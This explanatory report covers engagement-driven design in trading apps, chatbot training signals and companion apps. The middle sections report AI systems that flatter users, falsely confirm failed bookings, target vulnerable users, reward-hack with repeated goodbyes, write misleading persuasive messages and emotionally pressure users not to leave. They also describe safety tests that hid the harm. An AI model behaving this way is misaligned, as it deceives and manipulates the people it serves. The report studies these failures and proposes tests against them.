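The FCA has also compared whole apps. In *Playing the market*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues linked trading records to credit files. The study covered more than 176,000 accounts over seven months, Investment News NZ reports. Returns were significantly worse on apps with many engagement features than on apps with few, and large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common after the researchers adjusted for demographics. But only the apps with many features sold cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, usually with borrowed money. These products could account for much of the difference, and the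 researchers say they have not shown that the features cause losses.

### Did the apps do more good than harm?

Defenders of trading apps point out that the apps opened investing to people whom brokers had ignored. Their argument about cost is strong. Until October 2019, Charles Schwab, one of the largest American brokers, charged $4.95 for an online share trade, which is about 2% of a $240 account to buy and another 2% to sell. Schwab and its main rivals dropped the charge that month, after years of competition from Robinhood. In Britain, four trading-app firms opened 1.15 million accounts in the first four months of 2021, nearly twice as many as all other retail investment platforms together.

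Free trades can still have hidden costs. In December 2020 Robinhood paid $65 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had misled customers about payment for order flow. The SEC found that poor prices had cost customers $34.1 million more than they saved in commissions. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Low prices and wide access don't depend on scratch-off tickets. Robinhood had about 13 million accounts in May 2020. It removed the tickets and the confetti in spring 2021, and by November 2023 it had more than 23 million customers. Other things drove that growth, including a boom in share trading, but the company didn't need those features to remain popular or cheap. An operator that defends a prompt by pointing to the benefits of the whole product should be able to say what would be lost if it removed only the prompt.

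### The SEC's abandoned rule

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a general rule requiring brokers and investment advisers to check whether the technology they use with investors puts the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the conflict, and telling customers about it would not have been enough. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, worried that automated notifications and recommendations could subtly steer people towards whatever earned the firm most.

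The industry and two of the five commissioners objected. The proposal covered almost any method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, which critics said could include a spreadsheet or a retirement calculator. They also argued that existing rules required brokers to act in customers' best interest when making recommendations, and that the cost of reviewing so many tools would discourage firms from offering useful ones. In June 2025, under a new chair, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with others from Gensler's time. It said it would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

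The objection about breadth was fair, because a company that has to document every calculator will have less time to examine the prompts that matter. But existing rules on recommendations leave a gap, since brokers can argue that a list or notification isn't a recommendation. Britain regulates by outcome instead. Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to avoid foreseeable harm, and under its guidance they should not design features that exploit customers' behavioural biases. But the FCA found that some trading apps lacked adequate ways of making sure customers understood high-risk investments, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA’s Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*.

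### Event contracts and trading agents

Since the Massachusetts settlement, Robinhood has moved closer to betting with event contracts, which typically pay $1 if something happens, such as a team winning, and nothing if it doesn't. Customers traded 2.5 billion of these contracts through Robinhood in October 2025, and sport accounted for most of the recent growth in such markets, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, quarterly revenue from event contracts had grown more than sixfold. EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026) reports that this growth helped Robinhood set a revenue record even as its cryptocurrency revenue fell 55%.

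A broker that handles event contracts earns a fee whichever side wins, so unlike a bookmaker, it doesn't profit from its customers' losses. But it still earns more from every extra bet. At a fee of 1 cent on a 50-cent contract, someone who stakes the same $100 fifty times pays $100 in fees.

In September 2026, Robinhood announced Robinhood Agents, AI agents in its app that research and trade for customers. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and that Robinhood is offering them to its roughly 29 million customers. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent can use only the money in a separate account. Customers must approve each trade by default, but they can turn off this requirement at any time.

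More than 150,000 customers had already connected their own agents since May, and those agents used Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per customer. This isn't a count of trades, because the tools also supply market data.

According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that following its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. Nobody yet knows whether courts will agree. The comparison with a friend is weak, because a friend usually earns nothing when the customer trades. Robinhood earns money from the trade and plans to charge for most of the models by usage, so a Loop that checks the market all night can bring in money even if it never buys anything.

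Notifications and confetti work by catching a person's attention, and an agent running overnight doesn't need them. One decision the customer makes when setting up the strategy may lead to hundreds of trades, so a reviewer should look hardest at the set-up screen, including the strategies it suggests, how often they run and how much they may spend.

### Which part of the decision the assistant makes

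A feature that helps a user carry out a decision is much safer than one that prompts the decision. If a user types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the agent carries out an instruction, but if the agent writes that Ford is up 6% today and asks whether to buy some, it has supplied the idea, the stock and the timing. The same distinction applies to an assistant that suggests products or that finishes a report and offers to write three more.

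It helps to split the decision into parts, since the trials found that prompts can change one part without affecting another.

| Part of the decision | Prompt in a trading app | Prompt from an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | A notification that a stock has moved | An offer of another task after the user has finished |
| What to choose | A list of popular stocks | A single recommended product |
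| How much | A high default amount or loan | A subscription in place of a single purchase |
| When | An alert at a price the broker picked | A warning that a discount ends tonight |

Ontario's list changed what people traded but not how often, so an operator that counted only trades would have called it harmless. Reviewers can also check which parts of a decision the user had already made before each prompt appeared. For example, a price alert helps customers act on a decision they have already made if they set the price, but prompts a new decision if the broker set it. If the user had decided nothing beforehand and the operator earns money when the user accepts, the operator needs good evidence that the prompt helps the user.

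Some prompts make people reconsider. Before customers changed their investments, an American automated investment adviser showed them the tax they would owe. The company reported that customers who saw a bill of $5 or more were 62% less likely to go ahead. An AI shopping assistant could similarly show the yearly cost of a subscription before a customer signs up, though this would mean losing some sales.

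### Testing each prompt alone

Operators often release several prompts together and test only their combined effect, so the benefits of one prompt can mask the harm from another. The FCA avoided this by testing each feature in a separate group. If an assistant has three prompts, say a reorder reminder, a product suggestion and an offer of further tasks, the operator needs a group with none of them and a group for each. It should add a group with all three, because prompts can strengthen one another and the FCA didn't test combinations. The FCA had about 1,800 people in each group, enough to detect an 11% change in trades. It also required stronger evidence than usual for its main results, because comparing four features with a control increases the chance of at least one false positive.

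The operator also has to measure whether people were glad they acted. For purchases, it can count returns and cancellations and ask buyers a week later whether they would make the same choice. For further tasks, such as an extra report, it can check whether anyone opened the result. A prompt that raises purchases by 10% and returns by 1% is probably helping people find things they want. If people return most of the extra purchases, the operator should remove the prompt even if the rest are profitable.

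Approval screens need a separate test. Robinhood's default of asking before each trade protects customers only if they read the question, and people who see it 50 times a day will soon stop reading it. An operator can check how long users take to answer and how often they refuse. If nearly everyone approves within a second, even when a trade departs from the strategy they wrote down, the screen no longer protects them. It would then be better to ask only when the agent is about to do something unusual, such as spending more than before or buying a riskier kind of investment.

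## Choosing the signals that train and select a model

Designers write the notifications and lists in a trading app and can remove them one at a time, but they don't write a chatbot's individual replies, whose manner comes from training. If that training uses users' reactions, the pursuit of engagement can affect both the interface and what the chatbot tells people about their marriage, business plan or medication.

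### How users' reactions reach the model

A reward signal is a score used in training to make a model produce some answers more often than others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several signals at once. The company gives the model a prompt, rates the answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the higher-rated ones. When the signals rank the answers differently, the weight on each signal determines which answer gets the highest overall rating.

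Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on predicted user feedback. A flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight on feedback passes one third. If two teams each add a feedback signal with a weight of 20%, each can show that its own change is safe, but the combined weight is 40%, so the model will flatter users.

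Users' reactions can also shape a model that nobody trained on them, when developers use those reactions to choose among finished versions. Suppose five candidates differ at random in how much they flatter, and flattery correlates modestly (0.3) with a candidate's A/B test result. Picking the winner raises flattery by about 0.35 standard deviations on average. If each new set of candidates starts from the last winner, five updates raise it by about 1.7 standard deviations. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in roughly its first year.

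### Early experiments

The first public evidence comes from models far weaker than today's, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took a small language model tuned on novels and added a reward model, a second model that scored each possible reply by predicting whether the user would keep talking. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest score. The training data cost almost nothing, because every old conversation showed where the user had stopped.

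This lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a separate 30-day test, the company compared three things the reward model could predict.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that predicted whether people would keep talking increased conversation length the most and retention the least. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly found that users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, who had the longest sessions returned for fewer of them. That is only a correlation, but together the two results suggest that a lab can't use conversation length to measure whether people want to return to a product.

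Star ratings worked badly as a training target because Chai's users gave the top mark to 84% of the messages they rated. A reward model that predicted top marks therefore had little to learn from, and it made no clear difference to conversation length. A reward model that predicted three stars or more learned to avoid the worst replies and lengthened conversations by about 10%. The researchers didn't measure users' mood, sleep or relationships. They assumed that people who kept talking were enjoying themselves, an assumption that fails in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive use.

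In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for harm caused by training a model on user feedback. They took a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and trained it further, over several rounds, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They did this in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions.

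Harmful answers became more common in all four settings. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed, and simulated users, who couldn't see the failure themselves, tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. The trained model encouraged the 2% and gave everyone else good advice. Telling the two groups apart earned the highest score, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the 98% and advising everyone well would lose the approval of the 2%. The model used clues in each user's background to do this, even when those clues didn't describe the person as gullible. The same training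 taught it both whom to target and what to say, whereas a betting company needs one system to find the customer and another to choose the offer.

The obvious remedies partly failed:

- **Adding safety data.** The harm barely fell even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, but the model did better on safety tests.
- **Filtering.** A second model removed harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, and the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead.
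- **Standard tests.** Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. With only 2% of users open to manipulation, the model scored the same as before training.

The experiment used simulated users whose reactions the researchers chose, so it can't show how many real people reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. Later studies have confirmed that real people reward pleasing answers but have not tested whether a deployed model singles out vulnerable users.

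### Training Meta AI on hearts

Meta tried training its own chatbot on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

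| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which Meta trained on expert raters' judgements. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the method maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop. The version with the smaller weight supports that claim better. The 28% gain is also small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128.

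People often give a heart to a warm goodbye at the end of a chat, so the most heavily trained version sometimes repeated goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending love!" to a user who was still typing. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. The goodbyes are easy to notice, but the general shift towards a more cheerful tone is harder to judge. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user may most need to hear something unwelcome.

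Using heart reactions as a training signal also worked against safety. People rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model tended to give correct refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter out such examples, with little success, and relied on a separate safety signal to compensate.

Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, where a critic of engagement would expect more. An operator that wanted longer sessions would have had to pick a different signal, so it matters which reaction a lab uses.

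The same reward model can also help choose between finished versions. Across ten earlier models, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore reject a model that users would like less before any of them saw it. Han and colleagues advise doing this only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict, so labs can forecast approval far more easily than the outcomes it is supposed to indicate.

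### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, as well as an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also worsened it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

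The version that won the A/B tests was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in extravagant language.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a clearer warning than its own account suggests.

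OpenAI launched HH because the people who tried it liked it, and the testers' doubts carried little weight in the review process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI's work on emotional reliance was not yet part of launch reviews. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. But nobody had turned the rule into a test that a new version had to pass.

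Events then moved quickly:

- **24–25 April.** OpenAI released the update to all users.
- **27 April.** By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.
- **28 April.** OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **2 May.** The company published its longer account and called the launch "the wrong call".

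Some of the flattering replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

The version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI describes GG's responses as more balanced, which was presumably true compared with HH. GPT-4o, still sycophantic, stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

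A practical lesson from GG is that an operator should keep sycophancy scores for every past version of a model and choose in advance which version it would restore in an emergency. If it compares each candidate only with the version now in use, the model can drift a long way toward sycophancy in small steps, and the version it restores may be sycophantic too.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI made these commitments in its two accounts, the longer one and the earlier OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*:

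- treat personality, deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing by experts
- improve its automated tests and its A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec
- let some users opt in to an early "alpha" test before certain launches
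- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations
- collect and use feedback in a way that heavily weights long-term satisfaction
- train models, and write their system prompts, to steer them away from sycophancy
- give users more control over the chatbot's personality

The first promise most directly addresses the decision that went wrong, because it lets testers' doubts outweigh a favourable A/B test. The promise about long-term satisfaction is the hardest to keep, for the reason Meta's researchers gave. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

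Altman has since asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism takes this as a decision to pursue engagement even if it means more flattery. The phrase is ambiguous, because a company could also use those signals to find answers that users later regretted. To tell which is meant, outsiders would need to know which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

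### Why people prefer answers that mislead them

HH's success in testing probably wasn't due to chance. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. These models date from the GPT-4o period, so the percentages don't describe the chatbots on sale in late 2026.

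Three experiments then tested the effect on people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or questioned their behaviour. Those the chatbot endorsed rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants then wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of the endorsed group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

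Whether the chatbot's style was warm or neutral made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people the advice came from an AI. So a lab can't solve the problem by making the chatbot sound colder or labelling its advice as AI-generated. The endorsing answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Participants frequently called such answers objective or fair.

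The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap could come from criticism making people more apologetic, as well as from flattery making them less so. They also mostly measured people's intentions, after a single conversation. Myra Cheng, the lead author, worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026), but only a much longer study could test that.

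People rated the endorsing chatbot higher for quality and expected to return to it, so an operator choosing between models by ratings or retention would have picked the version that left people with worse judgement. Surveying users straight after the conversation can't correct for this, because users don't know what the chatbot left out.

### Models tuned to win an audience

Other companies use language models to write advertisements, campaign messages and posts, where the reward comes from an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, for this kind of competition. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who commented on the messages and chose between them. They then trained the model to write more like the winning message and, in the variant shown here,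 to predict the audience's comments. A different model checked the messages for false or misleading statements.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
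| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't penalize an invented detail. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the people giving the score couldn't see the facts either, which led to the false booking confirmations.

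The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger and more consistent than it is. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. In sales, Qwen became more misleading but won almost no extra contests, so competitive success can't fully explain the change.

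El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. The participants picked the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, so the training worked on humans as well as on simulated customers. They may have preferred those pitches because they were better written, rather than because of false claims. A company using such a system should still check each message against the product's specifications, because buyers' choices won't reveal the errors.

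### Comparing the signals a lab can use

| Signal | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term ratings | Plentiful, cheap and available at once | They reward flattery, and errors that users can't see |
| Delayed ratings | The user has had time to reconsider | Few people answer, and it is unclear which reply they are rating |
| Expert judgement | Can catch a fault that no metric covers | Experts are few, have their own tastes and may be overruled |
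| Written principles | State the goal before anyone sees the usage figures | They have no effect unless training and testing enforce them |
| Outcomes reported later | Closest to what the user needed | They arrive late, have many causes and may reflect a distorted view |

Short-term ratings are most reliable when users can check the answer themselves. A programmer whose code won't run has good reason to press thumbs down, but someone asking whether to leave a partner can't tell right away whether the advice was sound. A lab could therefore give these ratings normal weight in coding and little or none in personal advice. It could also treat a thumbs down as more informative than a thumbs up in every domain.

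Delayed ratings make it harder to tell which replies deserve credit or blame. Suppose someone receives 200 replies in a month and then reports being dissatisfied. If one bad reply was responsible, training on the rating would discourage the 199 others as well. The lab can reduce this problem by asking about a single conversation a week later, but it will still hear less from people who have quit. Testing 30-day retention takes at least 30 days, and retention can reflect habit as much as benefit.

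Experts caught a fault in HH that the figures didn't show, which is a strong argument for giving them a veto. But experts can be fooled. Georgetown Law cites research by Anthropic in which models of human preference often favoured a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Experts may also have different priorities from users, which is why Meta's researchers wanted to use hearts. One advantage experts have over users is that a model usually has no information about the expert who will judge it, as Williams and colleagues note, so training can't teach it to exploit that individual's weaknesses.

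Developers can build principles directly into training by having another model score each answer against them. This makes the principles easy to apply, but the scoring model may detect only blatant violations. In the booking experiment, the filter caught lies about a reservation but missed subtler attempts to discourage the trip.

Later outcomes are the most valuable signal when someone other than the user can confirm them, such as whether a booking exists or a program still works a month later. The outcomes of personal advice are harder to confirm. If a chatbot has convinced a user that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault, the user may report that ending the friendship went very well. Randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing average outcomes rules out some other explanations for a difference, but it doesn't correct the users' views of what happened.

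### Combining them so that flattery doesn't win

These signals fail in different ways, so a lab can use one to limit another. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. In the business-plan example, a minimum of 7 on the main signal would rule out the flattering answer however much weight user feedback had. This works only if the main signal gives flattering answers low scores, so the lab has to test that separately.

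It also needs some tests that it never trains on. Williams and colleagues' safety data improved the model's test scores while leaving most of its harmful behaviour in place, and a lab that relied on those scores would have believed the problem was solved. Three tests would be useful before any launch:

- **Tell each quarrel from both sides.** The tester describes the same dispute once as each party and asks who was right. If the model sides with the narrator in 80% of all tellings, it must have agreed with both parties in at least 60% of the disputes.
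- **Change only the user.** The tester asks the same question with a profile of an independent person and then of someone lonely and dependent on the chatbot. Different wording may be fine, but the model shouldn't advise one to keep taking medication and congratulate the other for stopping.
- **Read the best-rated conversations.** Reviewers look at the answers that earned the most approval, especially in personal advice, because general tests may not cover the situations in which a model learned to flatter.

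The lab should set the limits for these tests before it sees the A/B results. If a candidate model brings more people back and also agrees with both sides of more quarrels, the lab should treat the extra visits as a reason to investigate and hold the launch until it knows why people are coming back.

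## Deciding on companion, memory and adult features

An operator that gives its chatbot a name, a romantic manner and a memory for what users confide intends people to become attached to it, whereas training can make a chatbot flattering by accident. Attachment brings users back and may also do them good. Before launch, the operator needs to know whether its product comforts people, makes it hard for them to leave, or both.

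### What happens when a user says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues audited six popular companion apps. They had a language model play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times per app. Two researchers then marked the replies that used emotional pressure to stop the user leaving. PolyBuzz did this in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, never did it.

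The audit doesn't show that anyone at the other five companies planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend may try to keep a user from leaving even if the company never instructed it to. But Flourish's score shows that a companion can let users leave without such replies, and an operator that finds them in its own product and keeps them does so by choice.

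To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
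|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement applies only to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Of the 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative message, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

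The hint kept people chatting longest, yet it didn't make them significantly more likely to say they would quit, warn others or blame the company. An operator therefore has to ban it by rule, because customers won't punish it as they would a chatbot that describes grabbing their arm. The participants were paid and new to the chatbot, and the experiment measured minutes, so it doesn't show whether such replies bring people back the next day. An operator could repeat the audit on its own product within days and require Flourish's score of zero.

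### Whether companions ease loneliness

De Freitas also produced some of the best evidence in favour of companions. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), his team randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. These four groups were small, with 37 to 58 people in each.

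In a second trial, people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week and were about 6 points less lonely after a session than before it. This is good evidence that the sessions relieved loneliness that day. The evidence for a lasting effect is weak, because loneliness also fell gradually over the week in a control group that only answered the questions.

Trials with a tougher comparison have found less benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily companion chats with three weeks of word games and found no difference in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot group reported more desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which daily texting with a randomly assigned person eased loneliness more than texting with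 an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

The largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes liking a companion from wanting it. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks.

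At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their desire for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. The warm versions did not improve emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters finished slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, apparently because only the political conversations did any good.

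About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This resembles early dependence but isn't a diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who talk to a warm version about personal topics.

An operator can fairly count fifteen minutes of relief for a lonely person as a benefit, but that doesn't support a claim that the product treats loneliness. Operators also have a financial reason not to investigate further. On one companion app that De Freitas's team studied, conversations that mentioned loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the others, so a company that tracks session length will see its loneliest users as its best customers.

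### Personas and memory

A warm persona modestly raises use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at a warmth of about +0.5 and fell at higher levels of warmth. The median model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28, so making a typical assistant of that period a little friendlier moves it towards the peak.

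The operator can make the chatbot businesslike by default, since people found the warm versions no more helpful. It can also keep a friendly tone but forbid the chatbot from claiming to love, need or miss the user. This rule removes the most misleading part of a persona without depriving the user of any useful answers.

Memory gives people a reason to stay with one company, because someone who has confided in an app for two years can't take that history to a rival. The evidence that memory deepens attachment is thin. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a model that remembered earlier chats. Participants noticed, but memory had no effect on their well-being or how engaging they found the model, and it made them only slightly more inclined to see it as a friend. The study's four weeks of short chats may be too little to build the intimacy an operator should worry about.

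An operator can let users export and delete the information a chatbot stores about them. It can also have intimate details, such as those about a user's marriage, expire after a month or two unless the user chooses to keep them. Information about allergies should be kept longer.

### Romance, first messages and minors

According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), roughly half of Replika's users designated their companion as a romantic partner. No trial above isolates the effect of romantic or sexual chat, so the evidence comes mostly from users' own accounts. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports interviews with users of Replika and of a general assistant. All the Replika users described mental health benefits, often immediate relief from loneliness or anxiety. About a third of users across both products also reported harm, including shame about the relationship, and three Replika users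 had disturbing experiences during role-play. People who stay with an app long enough to join such a study probably like it more than those who left.

Erotic writing and romantic companionship are separate decisions, though operators often treat adult content as one. An assistant can help an adult write an erotic story without playing a lover who remembers the user and says goodnight. Both raise questions of taste and age, but playing a lover also raises the questions of attachment that Kirk and colleagues studied, so an operator could reasonably allow one and refuse the other.

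Messages that the bot sends first have the clearest commercial purpose. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites leaked documents in which Meta said such messages were meant to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Business Insider, which published the documents in July 2025, reported that a bot would write only to people who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and would stop if they didn't answer. Notifications raised trading in the experiments on trading apps, and a message from a companion may be harder to ignore because it seems to come from someone who cares. The safest version is a reminder that the user has set. An operator that goes further should at least bar emotional appeals and anything sent after a goodbye.

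Minors are valuable customers because habits formed at 14 can last. One survey of 1,060 teenagers found that 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support, so excluding minors would take away something that some of them value. But the trials that found relief from loneliness enrolled adults, so an operator that offers companions to children has no comparable evidence of benefit to weigh against the risk.

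### Replika

OpenAI faced these questions in 2020, two years before it released ChatGPT. Luka's companion app Replika was running on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users had fallen in love with their companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

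Krueger and others thought OpenAI's arrangement with Replika was too risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", so an operator launching a similar feature now can't claim the industry had no warning.

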